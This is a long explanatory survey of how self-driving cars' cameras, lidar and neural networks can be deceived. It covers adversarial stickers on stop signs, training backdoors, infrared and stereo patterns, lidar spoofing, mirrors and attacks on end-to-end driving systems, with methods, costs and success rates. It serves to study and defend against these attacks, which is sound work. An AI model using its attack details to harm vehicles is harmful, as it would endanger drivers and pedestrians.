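Querying a website is much easier than querying a passing car. The black-box attack that Evans and his colleagues ran on ordinary photographs took about 30,000 queries per success. If each query meant changing a sign and waiting one minute for the next robotaxi, 30,000 queries would take three weeks of continuous work. An attacker who owns a car with the same software could instead show its camera pictures in a garage, or extract the network from the car's computer and run a white-box attack.

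### Why adversarial examples exist

Szegedy and his colleagues first thought that adversarial examples lay in rare pockets scattered among ordinary images, according to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). Later experiments undermined this idea by showing that adversarial examples form dense regions instead of isolated points. Two other explanations have received the most attention since.

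Goodfellow and his co-authors attributed this vulnerability to linearity. Engineers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. In a nearly linear network, many small changes to the input can add up, much as they do in the 150,528-input example. This account explains why one step along the gradient works against so many networks, and why even very simple classifiers are vulnerable. It also offers a reason for transfer, since models that learn the same task may end up with similar weights.

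*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account directly. Many networks consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined at their edges, and the paper describes a way to find exactly where a straight line between two images crosses from one piece to another. If the linear account were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece, but they lay on different pieces. The network was also markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. A step along the gradient can still raise the loss when the network isn't linear along that step, so the success of the fast method doesn't prove that networks are linear.

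Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the training data. They define a feature as any function *g* that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry something looks. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E [ *y* × *g*(*x*) ] ≥ *ρ*, for some *ρ* above 0

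It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the attacker has made the worst permitted change:

E [ min *y* × *g*(*x* + *δ*) ] ≥ *γ*, for some *γ* above 0, with the minimum over every *δ* in *Δ*

Suppose a faint background texture has an average agreement of 0.3 with the correct label, and an attacker can shift it by 1.0 without anyone noticing. The attack lowers the average to −0.7, so the texture becomes evidence for the wrong class. Ordinary training treats this texture the same way as a feature people would recognise, because both raise accuracy.

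To test whether such fragile features exist in real photographs, the researchers took small images of everyday objects and animals and altered each one slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. They then changed the label to match, so a picture that anyone would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures classified ordinary, unaltered photographs with good accuracy. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real cats from them.

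In a second experiment they tried to remove the fragile features. They took a network trained to resist attacks and, for each training image, built a new picture that produced nearly the same internal values in that network. They started each picture from an unrelated image, so features that the resistant network ignored would no longer match the label. Ordinary training on the new pictures produced a classifier with good accuracy both on normal images and under attack. When they built the pictures with a standard network instead, the classifier had good normal accuracy but almost no resistance to attacks.

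These experiments are strong evidence that fragile features contribute to the problem, but they don't show that such features are the only cause. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention that another researcher constructed adversarial examples that don't use fragile features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of trained weights. If that is right, they should transfer to other networks less well than examples that rely on features many networks learn.

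Others dispute what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts that people also use to recognize things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than hidden statistical patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, on the grounds that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as still having no widely accepted explanation.

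The two main accounts can both be partly right, because linearity concerns how small changes accumulate and the other account concerns which patterns a network relies on. The second is more worrying for someone testing a car, because a detector may owe part of its high test score to the same fragile features that an attacker will manipulate. Collecting more photographs of the same kind won't reduce its reliance on them.

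### From an image file to a street sign

An attack on a real sign can't rely on changes of 1/255 per pixel, because printers can't reproduce them and a camera's own noise may be larger. The attacker also controls only the sign, not the trees behind it, and the car sees the sign from a different distance and angle in every frame. Early researchers fooled a classifier by photographing printed adversarial images with a phone held roughly straight on, but others found that small changes of viewpoint often removed the effect.

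Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved much of this problem with a method called Expectation over Transformation. Instead of optimising one image, the attacker optimises the average result over many ways in which the camera might see it:

maximise E [ log *P*(target label | *t*(*x*′)) − *λ* × distance between *t*(*x*′) and *t*(*x*) ]

Each *t* is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or added camera noise. *P* is the probability that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen label, and *λ* sets how heavily the method penalises visible changes. At every step the computer draws a new batch of transformations, computes the gradient for each, averages the gradients and adjusts the image. A change that works from only one angle adds little to the average, so the method favours changes that work from many angles.

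In simulation, the researchers altered 1,000 photographs and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the network returned the attacker's label 96.4% of the time. For solid objects, they treated the rendering of a 3D model as part of the transformation, then printed two objects in colour and photographed each 100 times. The network classified a toy turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong object in 16 and as a turtle in 2. The attack worked less well on a baseball, which the network classified as espresso in 59 photographs and correctly in 10. Fooling the network from a wider range of viewpoints generally requires a more visible change.

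Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, which appeared at a conference in 2018, used the same idea of averaging against stop signs. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), searches for a pattern *δ* that minimises

*λ* × size of (*M* × *δ*) + *NPS* + E [ *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + *T*ᵢ(*M* × *δ*)), *y*\*) ]

The mask *M* is 1 where the attacker may place a sticker and 0 elsewhere, so the pattern stays on the sign and can take the shape of ordinary graffiti. *NPS*, the non-printability score, rises when the pattern uses colours far from those a printer can produce. The last term is the average loss for the target label *y*\* over many images *x*ᵢ of the sign, and *T*ᵢ moves and tilts the pattern to match the sign in each image. Some of these images were real photographs taken from different distances and angles, because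 simulated transformations can miss physical effects.

The position of the stickers mattered as well. The researchers first let the pattern cover the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated the changes in a few places. The classifier was most vulnerable in those places, so they put the stickers there and ran the optimisation again.

The researchers tested the results on two classifiers they had trained. One recognised 17 kinds of US road sign with 91% accuracy. The other used a German collection, with US stop signs replacing the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate. The attack aimed to make the first classifier return "speed limit 45" and the second "speed limit 80". Stationary tests covered 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. For the road tests, the researchers filmed with a phone from a car that started about 250 feet away and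 drove at up to 20 miles an hour, then classified every tenth frame.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary tests with the target label | Video frames with the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster with subtle changes | US signs | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 10 of 15 | Not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | US signs | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
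| Stickers resembling abstract art | German signs | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

The US classifier recognised the unaltered stop sign in every test, so the errors came from the stickers and not from the distance or the light.

These results show that a physical pattern can fool a sign classifier from many positions, which was in doubt at the time. They are weaker evidence about whether a car would stop. The stationary tests covered only the last 12 metres before the sign, and a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about that distance to stop when it brakes hard. The videos started farther away, but the car was moving more slowly.

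The attack's success also depends on how the car combines its frames. Eykholt and colleagues expected it to take a majority vote, and an attack that fools the network in 85% of frames would almost always win that vote. Suppose instead that the car brakes whenever the network detects a stop sign in even one frame, that it reads the sign correctly in the other 15% of frames, and that errors in different frames are independent. The attack would then have to succeed in all of the roughly 35 frames of the earlier example, which has about a 0.3% chance of happening. But a car with this rule would also brake for every momentary false detection, so a designer may prefer the vote.

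The experiment also made the attack easier because the researchers had full access to both classifiers and cropped the sign out of each image by hand before classification. When they used a partly random crop instead, the stickers produced the target label about 70% of the time on the US classifier and 60% on the German one, though the classifiers still misread the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

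A car's camera images are not cropped to the sign, so the car needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene first. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), several studies concluded that the altered signs of that period were not dangerous to detectors, though other attacks had succeeded against detectors. The RP2 team soon reported that an improved version of its method worked on a detector, and researchers have since retested RP2 on production cars.

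### Backdoors

An attacker who can interfere with training can choose the pattern that will fool the network instead of having to search for one. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a case in which a company sends its data and a network design to an outside firm for training. The company tests the finished network on photographs it kept back and accepts it if it is accurate enough. A dishonest trainer therefore wants a network that passes this test but gives a wrong answer whenever a chosen trigger appears.

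The main technique is data poisoning, as in the earlier example of the yellow square on stop signs. The trainer adds images with a trigger and a false label to the normal training data, and the network learns to link the trigger to the false label while also learning the real task. In a first experiment with handwritten digits, one trigger was a small "x" in the corner.

The researchers then built a backdoored recogniser for US road signs, with triggers that included a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign. The network reliably responded to the triggers, and its accuracy on normal images fell by less than 1%. The company's check would miss such a backdoor. If only one of 10,000 test photographs showed a stop sign with a yellow note, the backdoor would lower the measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

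Retraining part of the network didn't remove the problem. Companies often adapt someone else's trained network to a new task by retraining only its last few layers, which takes much less computation than starting again. When the researchers adapted their backdoored US network to Swedish road signs, it performed 25% worse on average on images containing the trigger, because the retained earlier layers still responded to it. The trigger reduced accuracy generally but no longer switched the output to one chosen label, so the attacker had less control than before. Even so, a company that adapted the network using entirely clean Swedish data could still inherit the fault.

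Gu and colleagues point out two advantages for an attacker of using a backdoor rather than stickers like those of RP2. The attacker can choose an inconspicuous trigger, while RP2 has to use whatever pattern the optimisation produces. Backdoors may also still work after researchers solve the problem of adversarial examples, because engineers build networks to detect particular patterns and respond to them. A network that resisted every small change to its input could still have learned to treat a yellow note as part of a speed limit sign.

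## How can a self-driving car's cameras and lidar be deceived?

When an attacker puts stickers on a stop sign, the camera records them accurately but the network misreads the image. Other attacks corrupt the sensor's measurements, using light that people can't see, patterns that distort distance estimates, or laser pulses that a lidar sensor records as echoes of its own. Many of these attacks require no knowledge of the network, because the data it receives already represent a different scene.

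### Patches on the road

Lane centring, a common Level 2 feature, estimates the lane lines from camera images and steers towards the middle of the lane. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2021), Takami Sato and colleagues attacked it with a large printed patch that resembled dirt on the road. The patch used only shades of grey and left the real lane lines visible, but the lane-detection network output lines that bent to one side.

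The patch was harder to optimise than a sticker on a stop sign because the attack changes the car's path. Once the car has moved 10 cm sideways, its camera sees the patch from a position it would not have reached without the attack. The researchers therefore computed the steering that the current patch would cause, moved a simulated car accordingly, redrew the camera image from the new position and adjusted the patch to bend the path further.

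Sato's team tested a white-box attack on openpilot in 80 scenarios built from recorded drives. It succeeded in more than 97% of them, in about 0.9 seconds on average, which is faster than most drivers react. A car touches the lane line after drifting only 0.29 metres on a local road or 0.74 metres on a motorway, figures that *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) takes from Sato's work. In a real car, the team fed a simulated attack into the software instead of driving over a patch, so the experiment shows how a car responds to false lane lines, but not how a full-sized patch would survive rain and traffic.

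### Infrared light on signs

Digital cameras can detect near-infrared light, which people can't see, so an attacker can light a sign with a pattern that appears in the camera image but not to a passer-by. Manufacturers could block this light with a filter, but many cars have none. According to *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025), filters add cost, weaken the camera in low light and make lane markings harder to detect.

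Earlier attackers who shone infrared lasers at signs could cause a wrong label but couldn't choose which one. Infrared projectors offer finer control and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Zimmer and colleagues got much of that control for less than $50 by shining an infrared torch through a transparent film printed with small squares. The light shifts the sign's colour in the camera image, mostly in the red channel, except where the squares block it.

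The attack was black-box, so the attacker could not see inside the classifier but could submit images and read its scores. A random search chose where to put the squares, averaging over distances, angles and brightness levels as in Expectation over Transformation. In digital tests on two sign classifiers, the pattern turned stop signs into speed limit signs in up to 76% of cases for German signs and 98% for US signs. Changing a speed limit sign to the highest available limit worked in up to 99.9% of cases for German signs and 100% for US signs, probably because speed limit signs already look alike.

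Zimmer and colleagues report success rates of up to 100% in physical tests, including some from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. Daylight weakens the effect because the torch has a fixed power. The digital tests simulated surroundings of up to 5,000 lux, about as bright as an overcast day, but direct sunshine is many times brighter. The attack also assumes that the car relies on cameras alone, though Zimmer and colleagues expect that a car with a map will probably brake if it reads 20 km/h where the map shows 80.

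### Stripes that change the distance

Some cars, drones and robots estimate distance with stereo vision, which uses two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two images, while a distant one appears in almost the same place. The software finds the same point in both images, measures the horizontal shift *d* in pixels and computes

distance = *f* × *B* / *d*

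where *B* is the gap between the cameras and *f* is their focal length in pixels. If *f* is 1,000 and *B* is 0.3 metres, a shift of 30 pixels means that the object is 10 metres away.

The software finds the shift by trying many values and picking the one at which the images match best. Stripes produce several equally good matches. If they repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels fit as well as 30, so the software may place the surface at 15 or 7.5 metres.

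The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that researchers in Florida and Japan found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks. In one scenario, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team used both simulations and a real vehicle at a closed test site. The announcement gives no success rates and doesn't specify what the attacker knew about the software. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that the same error can happen naturally, for instance with the regular bars of a fence, which makes it a safety problem too.

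It is less clear how simple the pattern can be. The Florida team found that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. But in *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a plainly repeated texture barely fooled a network, which estimated the distance as 7.1 metres instead of 7, so that paper's attack also optimises the gaps between the repeated parts. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) identifies dense gaps, repeated blocks and sharp detail as the properties that matter, and describes tests in which a ground vehicle drove up to printed patches. Whether stripes alone fool a given car probably depends on its matching software.

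An attacker can use the same weakness to hide an object. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a camouflage texture that makes an object's estimated depth merge with the background. The texture caused a complete driving stack to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths.

### False echoes

A lidar times the echo of each laser pulse and computes

distance = speed of light × waiting time / 2

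The lidar divides the distance the light has travelled by two because the light goes out and back. Light that returns after 133 billionths of a second has travelled 40 metres, so the object is 20 metres away.

The lidar's receiver also responds to similar light from other sources. In an injection attack, the attacker creates a false point at a chosen distance by firing a pulse that arrives when an echo from that distance would. A timing error of 6.7 billionths of a second moves the point by a metre, so the attacker has to know precisely when the lidar will fire. Many such points can form the outline of a car or a wall.

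A removal attack can work without that precision. The attacker floods the receiver with pulses, and the lidar records random distances instead of the real ones. A detector then finds no recognisable shape where a pedestrian is standing.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested both attacks on nine lidars because earlier work had concentrated on a single older model. Older lidars fire on a regular schedule, so an attacker who detects a few pulses can predict the next. Newer ones may fire at slightly random times. Some also give their pulses a recognisable pattern, or fingerprint, and reject echoes without it. Of the nine lidars listed by Guesmi and Shafique (2024) in *Navigating Threats*, five of the six newer models randomise their timing, and none of the three older ones does.

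These features effectively deterred the injection of false objects, according to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds*, but removal attacks worked on both generations. Random timing gives little protection against a flooding attack because the attacker doesn't need to predict any particular pulse. Nagata and colleagues report that flooding removed almost all points across an 80-degree arc.

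An attacker may not need light at all. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomLiDAR*, manipulated a lidar's output with electromagnetic interference.

### Tests on moving vehicles

To attack the lidar on a moving car, a laser has to stay aimed at it, which isn't necessary in a laboratory bench test. For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a system that finds a passing car's lidar, tracks it and aims the laser automatically. They also changed the removal attack, which hides an object from the lidar, so that the laser fires only while the lidar scans that object. The changed attack works even on lidars that fingerprint their pulses, and the attacker needed no access to the car's software.

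Sato and colleagues attacked a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h and showed that attacks could work from as far as 110 metres away. Objects disappeared in at least 96% of attempts, and the attack kept working until the vehicle was 20 metres from the object. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 17 metres to stop from 60 km/h, so even if it braked immediately at that point, it would stop only about 3 metres short of the object.

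The researchers ran the experiments at night on a private road, with a licensed driver in the vehicle. They tested object removal on a vehicle with a first-generation lidar running Autoware, an open-source driving system, but drove it at only 5 km/h to avoid damaging the site. The study is therefore good evidence that an attacker can hide an object from a fast-moving lidar, but weaker evidence about what a complete modern car would do at high speed.

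### Better detectors and phantom cars

Tests with real lasers usually cover only a few detectors, many of them old. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, instead simulated the attacks on recordings from Waymo cars, testing nine detectors on 195 drives of about 20 seconds each. To simulate injection, they placed copies of real vehicles' lidar points 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car and removed any points that nearer objects would have blocked. To simulate removal, they deleted 90% to 100% of the points in a sector around a real vehicle, using rates that Sato's team had measured. Each attack lasted about 3.2 seconds, and none used any knowledge of the detector.

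The table gives results for four of the detectors. The normal score is mean average precision, which goes up to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more real objects and raises fewer false alarms. The phantom is a parked car made of 500 to 1,000 points.

| Detector | Normal score | Phantom car detected | Real vehicle missed, 20-degree sector | Real vehicle missed, 60-degree sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
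| CenterPoint, one frame | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet, one frame with camera | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| CenterPoint, four frames | 69.1 | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| PTT, 32 frames | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The attack hides vehicles less well over the wider sector because the laser has to cover more directions and removes only 90% of the points. The better detectors can often find the vehicle from the remaining points, but they are also more likely to detect a car that isn't there.

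This barely showed up in test accuracy. CenterPoint detected the phantom parked car in about a third of cases, but its score fell only from 65.7 to 65.2. The score averages over every object in the drive, so one extra car hardly changes it.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that a common training method makes detectors vulnerable to injection attacks. To give a detector more examples, engineers copy vehicles from one lidar scene and paste them into another, sometimes in places where a real lidar could not have recorded them. A detector trained this way may learn to accept pasted cars, including those an attacker injects. As a test, the researchers added a memory of earlier observations to one detector. The memory helped slightly against removal attacks but in most cases made injection more successful, which is evidence against the idea that the detectors simply lacked context. The evidence against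 the training method is indirect, because the experiment changed the memory and not the pasting.

The percentages also depend on a strict rule that counts a detection only if the detector's box overlaps the correct one by at least 70% (the volume the boxes share divided by the total volume they cover). A car might still brake for a phantom whose box overlaps less, or avoid a real vehicle that the test counts as missed. The detectors' ranking is probably more informative than the exact rates, although nobody has yet confirmed that ranking with real lasers.

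### Mirrors and sheets

Lidars have trouble with mirrors even when nobody is attacking them. A pulse that hits a mirror may bounce off, hit another object and return by the same route. The lidar assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line, so it records a point behind the mirror at

recorded distance = distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the object

If a mirror stands 10 metres ahead and reflects a parked car 8 metres from it, the lidar records a car 18 metres ahead. A mirror can also hide an object by deflecting the lidar's pulses, for example into the sky, so that no echo returns.

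Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tried both methods outdoors with mirrors costing around $60. The attacker knew the road and the usual position of a lidar on a car, but had no access to the software. On a real vehicle running Autoware, the reflections produced false objects and triggered unsafe decisions such as emergency braking. The researchers repeated the attacks in simulated traffic to avoid endangering anyone.

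The attacker has less control than with a laser because the phantom is a copy of something nearby and moves as the car moves. The phantom may also be unusually dim. In *MirrorGuard* (2026), phantoms recorded on real roads returned only about 14% to 17% as much light as the background at the same distance. Even a white parked car produced a dark phantom, although an attacker could look for a brighter object to reflect.

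A surface that returns too little light can also cause a false detection. *Invisible but Detected*, by Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, describes an attack that uses sheets of material that lidar measures poorly. When placed on the road, the sheets leave a gap in the lidar's ground points, much like the shadow behind a real obstacle, so the detector may report an obstacle in front of the gap.

### Putting the car in the wrong place

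A car can also use lidar to work out where it is. In scan matching, software shifts and rotates the latest cloud of points until it lines up with earlier scans or a stored map, and the best fit gives the car's position. Scan matching can tolerate some missing points, since lorries and pedestrians constantly block parts of the view. An attacker who fires at a random part of the scene therefore usually achieves little.

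Nagata and colleagues looked for places where a few points matter most. A long, flat wall fixes the car's distance from the wall but not its position along it. If the only other object in range is a kiosk, the points on the kiosk do nearly all the work of fixing the second direction. Nagata and colleagues calculate this as

importance of a point = | **u** · **v** |

Here **u** is the direction in which the whole scan fixes the position least firmly, and **v** is the direction in which this one point fixes it most firmly. Both have length 1, so the score is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. The attacker adds up the scores in each part of the view and looks for a place where high-scoring points are close enough together for one laser to reach. In simulation, a removal attack from a random position caused an average error of 1.1 metres, while one from the position chosen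 by this method caused an error of 14.1 metres.

They then attacked a ground robot outdoors. The attacker knew the robot's route and its type of lidar, but not which localisation algorithm it used:

| Attack | KISS-ICP | A-LOAM | hdl_localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 8.4 m | 6.1 m | 4.2 m |
| Injection | 4.8 m | 4.1 m | 2.8 m |

Even the smallest of these errors is several times 0.74 metres, the deviation that puts a car on the line of a motorway lane. Injection had done better in simulation, but with real equipment the attackers could inject only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 horizontal layers. The ranking of attacks in simulation may therefore not hold outdoors.

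The robot relied on lidar alone, without the satellite receiver or inertial measurement unit that a self-driving car would normally have. An inertial unit would probably show that the vehicle had not suddenly moved four metres sideways, and Nagata and colleagues recommend one as a defence. Their results are stronger evidence of a risk to simple delivery robots and fixed-route shuttles than to robotaxis.

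Other researchers have attacked localisation without a laser. *MirrorDrift* (2026) uses a moving mirror. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) describes infrared-absorbing roadside sheets that hide parts of the scene the software needs for matching. The sheets still work when misaligned by up to 30 degrees.

### Fooling two sensors at once

Sensor fusion should make most of these attacks harder, since a laser aimed at the lidar doesn't change the camera image. Guesmi and Shafique explain that designers assume at least one sensor will usually be reliable.

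An attacker can deceive a car that combines camera and lidar data by spoofing the lidar in a way that agrees with the camera. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that existing lidar spoofing attacks couldn't disrupt this camera-lidar fusion, because a false car in an empty part of the road has no match in the image. They instead placed false lidar points in the same direction from the camera as a real car, but at a different distance. A camera measures direction much better than distance, so the false points still match the car in the image, and the fusion software may accept the false distance.

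Another approach is to build an object that both sensors miss. In 2021, a group of researchers did this with an attack called MSF-ADV (MSF stands for "multi-sensor fusion"). They started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, whose surface consists of many small triangles. The attack moves the corners of these triangles, which changes both how the object looks to a camera and where laser pulses hit it. In simplified form, it searches for a shape *S* that minimises

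E [ camera detection score of *S* + lidar detection score of *S* ] + *λ* × roughness of *S*

The average covers different positions of the object in front of the car, and the roughness term keeps the surface smooth enough to print.

To follow a gradient, the attacker has to calculate how moving each corner changes both scores. The researchers simulated the camera image with a renderer that allows this calculation. For the lidar, they calculated where each simulated pulse would meet the surface.

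The lidar network caused a further difficulty because such networks often divide space into cells and summarise each one, for example by the number of points and their average height. If a corner of the shape moves slightly, a point may jump from one cell to the next, or nothing may change at all, so there is no useful gradient. The researchers replaced the jump with a gradual change, in which a point near a boundary counts partly towards both cells. They could then compute the gradient for both sensors, adjust the shape and repeat.

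The attacker knew the camera and lidar networks completely. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across several types of object and fusion algorithms, and in a driving simulator a car with an industry-grade system hit the object in every run. The researchers also printed objects and recorded them with a real camera and lidar to check that the attack still worked. They did not show that a commercial robotaxi would hit one, and the attack is harder when the attacker doesn't know the networks.

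A fused system can also fail if it relies too heavily on one sensor. In the ATLAS tests, when the attack removed the lidar points in a 20-degree sector, LoGoNet missed every vehicle even though its camera image was unaltered. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026) simulates an attack that combines infrared light with lidar spoofing, as an example of how attackers may exploit the redundancy that designers add for safety.

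### Cost, access and control

None of the attacks so far involve touching the car, but someone who can touch it may have an easier job. In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented the perspective-shift attack, in which the attacker puts a particular kind of tape over a lidar or a camera. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, notes that both sensors are accessible from outside and that owners rarely check them, but his short account gives no success rates. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, study how scratches on a camera's lens can similarly disturb estimates of depth.

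| Channel | Cost or equipment | Access and knowledge | Control over the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road patch | Large printed patch | Road surface; full knowledge of the network in the 2021 tests | Chosen direction of drift |
| Infrared pattern on a sign | Under $50 | A place near the sign; scores from a classifier | Chosen label, but weaker in bright light |
| Repeating pattern | Projector or printed pattern | A surface in view of both cameras | Object appears nearer or farther away |
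| Laser pulses | Laser with tracking and aiming equipment | Clear view of the lidar; no access to software | Can single out one car; removal works better than injection on newer lidars |
| Mirror | About $60 | Roadside; no access to software | Phantom copies a nearby object |
| Shaped object | 3D printer and computing time | Road surface; full knowledge of both networks | Hides only itself |
| Tape on a sensor | Tape | Physical contact with the car | Stays with one car |

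An attacker using one of the cheap methods usually has to wait for a suitable car to arrive from the right direction. With a laser, the attacker can choose the car and the moment, but *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that spoofing requires precise aim, close timing and keeping the laser on the sensor continuously. The paper proposes hiding malware inside the lidar and triggering it remotely, so the attacker would not need to keep a laser on the car. The attacker would first have to get the malware into the sensor, for instance through the supply chain, which is much harder than leaving a mirror at the roadside.

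## What changes when one model drives the whole car or reads language?

Because an end-to-end system is a single network, engineers can train all of it together and use driving errors to correct the part that interprets images. In the older chain, a detector learns to draw accurate boxes around objects whether or not those boxes help the car drive. A drawback of the newer design, described in *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), is that the parts of the network pass each other latent features, internal numbers with no fixed meaning, instead of a list of objects.

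Several safety checks need a list of detected objects. With it, software can check whether a pedestrian has vanished between two frames, whether the map shows a stop sign where the camera found none, or whether the planned path runs through a detected van. Engineers can also measure how often the detector misses something, separately from the planner's errors. Sahu and colleagues point out that many programs for detecting attacks also need bounding boxes or classification scores, so they can't run on a network that produces neither.

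Designers can keep some of these checks. Interfuser, an end-to-end research system, also outputs a map of nearby objects and information about traffic rules. A safety controller uses these to restrict the car's steering, throttle and brakes. Transfuser, a similar system, has no such controller.

### Two end-to-end drivers under attack

Sahu and colleagues attacked both systems in CARLA, a driving simulator, on one 1,130-metre route through heavy traffic. The attacker had no access to either network and could not query it. The attacks changed the camera images but not the lidar data, which both systems also use.

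One attack, Poltergeist, uses sound to disturb the motion sensors in a camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture. The researchers simulated it by blurring the images directly. They scored each drive as

driving score = percentage of route completed × penalty for each violation

A collision with a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, a collision with another vehicle by 0.6, and running a red light by 0.7. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles and a pedestrian therefore scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 18.

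| System | Blurred frames | Driving score | Route completed | Collisions | Average distance from lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | None | 100 | 100% | 0 | 0.23 m |
| Transfuser | Every 11th | 36 | 100% | 2 | 0.22 m |
| Transfuser | Every 4th | 18 | 100% | 3 | 0.13 m |
| Transfuser | All | 0.13 | 65% | 11 | 1.47 m |
| Interfuser | None | 74 | 74% | 0 | 0.14 m |
| Interfuser | Every 11th | 70 | 100% | 0 | 0.19 m |
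| Interfuser | Every 4th | 26 | 75% | 1 | 0.10 m |
| Interfuser | All | 1.5 | 9% | 2 | 5.13 m |

The simulator ran at 20 frames a second, so blurring every 11th frame meant about two bad images a second. Interfuser lost points even without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues say the attacks harmed Interfuser less overall because of its safety controller. That is plausible, but the two systems also differ in other ways.

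The other attacks gave less consistent results. Electromagnetic interference, which adds coloured strips to the image, stopped Transfuser after about 3 metres when it was strong and affected every frame. When equally strong interference affected every fourth frame, Transfuser scored a perfect 100. Interfuser scored 100 in three of its nine drives with interference, compared with 74 without it. The table appears to give one drive per setting, and a slightly different steering command early on can change the traffic for the rest of the drive. The collapse under continuous blur is probably too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences may not be.

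The researchers also built a detector that needs no list of objects. It compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, and compares each set of images with the previous set. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each. But they had trained it on the same three attacks, and they did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

### How errors grow or fade in a closed loop

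A simple model shows why the same disturbance can be harmless in one car and disastrous in another. Let *e*ₜ be the car's distance from the centre of its lane at frame *t*, and suppose that each attacked frame pushes the car a further distance *d* to the side:

*e*ₜ₊₁ = *a* × *e*ₜ + *d*

The number *a* describes how the car responds to being off-centre. If *a* is 0.9, the car removes a tenth of the error in every frame. If a push *d* of 2 cm comes in every frame, the error levels off at *d*/(1 − *a*), or 20 cm. If the push comes only every 11th frame, the car recovers most of the distance before the next push and is never more than about 3 cm off-centre.

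If *a* is 1.05, the existing error grows by 5% every frame. This can happen when a network has learned by imitating human drivers. They mostly stay near the middle of the lane, so the view from anywhere else is unfamiliar to the network and it steers worse there. A push of 2 cm in every frame then takes the car 2.4 metres off-centre in 40 frames, or two seconds. Even a single push of 2 cm would grow to a metre in four seconds.

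The Poltergeist results are consistent with this. When the blur was intermittent, both systems stayed about as close to the lane centre as they did without an attack, so they were correcting their errors. When it was continuous, they drifted far from the centre. But Transfuser had two or three collisions under intermittent blur, even though it held its lane well. Steering back afterwards can't undo a collision, so one bad image at the wrong moment may be enough to cause harm.

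Tests on recorded drives miss both effects because they are open-loop, meaning that the next image comes from the recording no matter what the network decides. *Driving in Corner Case*, by Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), describes a test platform that closes the loop by generating a realistic camera image from the car's new position.

The platform then makes another road user the adversary. It first lets the tested network drive through recorded traffic and stores its path. Next, it takes 32 paths that a prediction model considers possible for a nearby vehicle and scores each as

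score = probability of the path × earliness of the collision × smoothness

The vehicle follows the highest-scoring path, which tends to be one that a real driver might take and that leads to an early collision. The end-to-end networks UniAD and VAD did much worse in this traffic, even though nobody had tampered with their sensors.

### Models that read

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and returns text. A vision-language-action model also returns an action, such as a path for the next few seconds. Developers hope that these models will cope with situations that rarely appear in driving data, such as a handwritten detour notice, because the models have learned from a much wider range of material.

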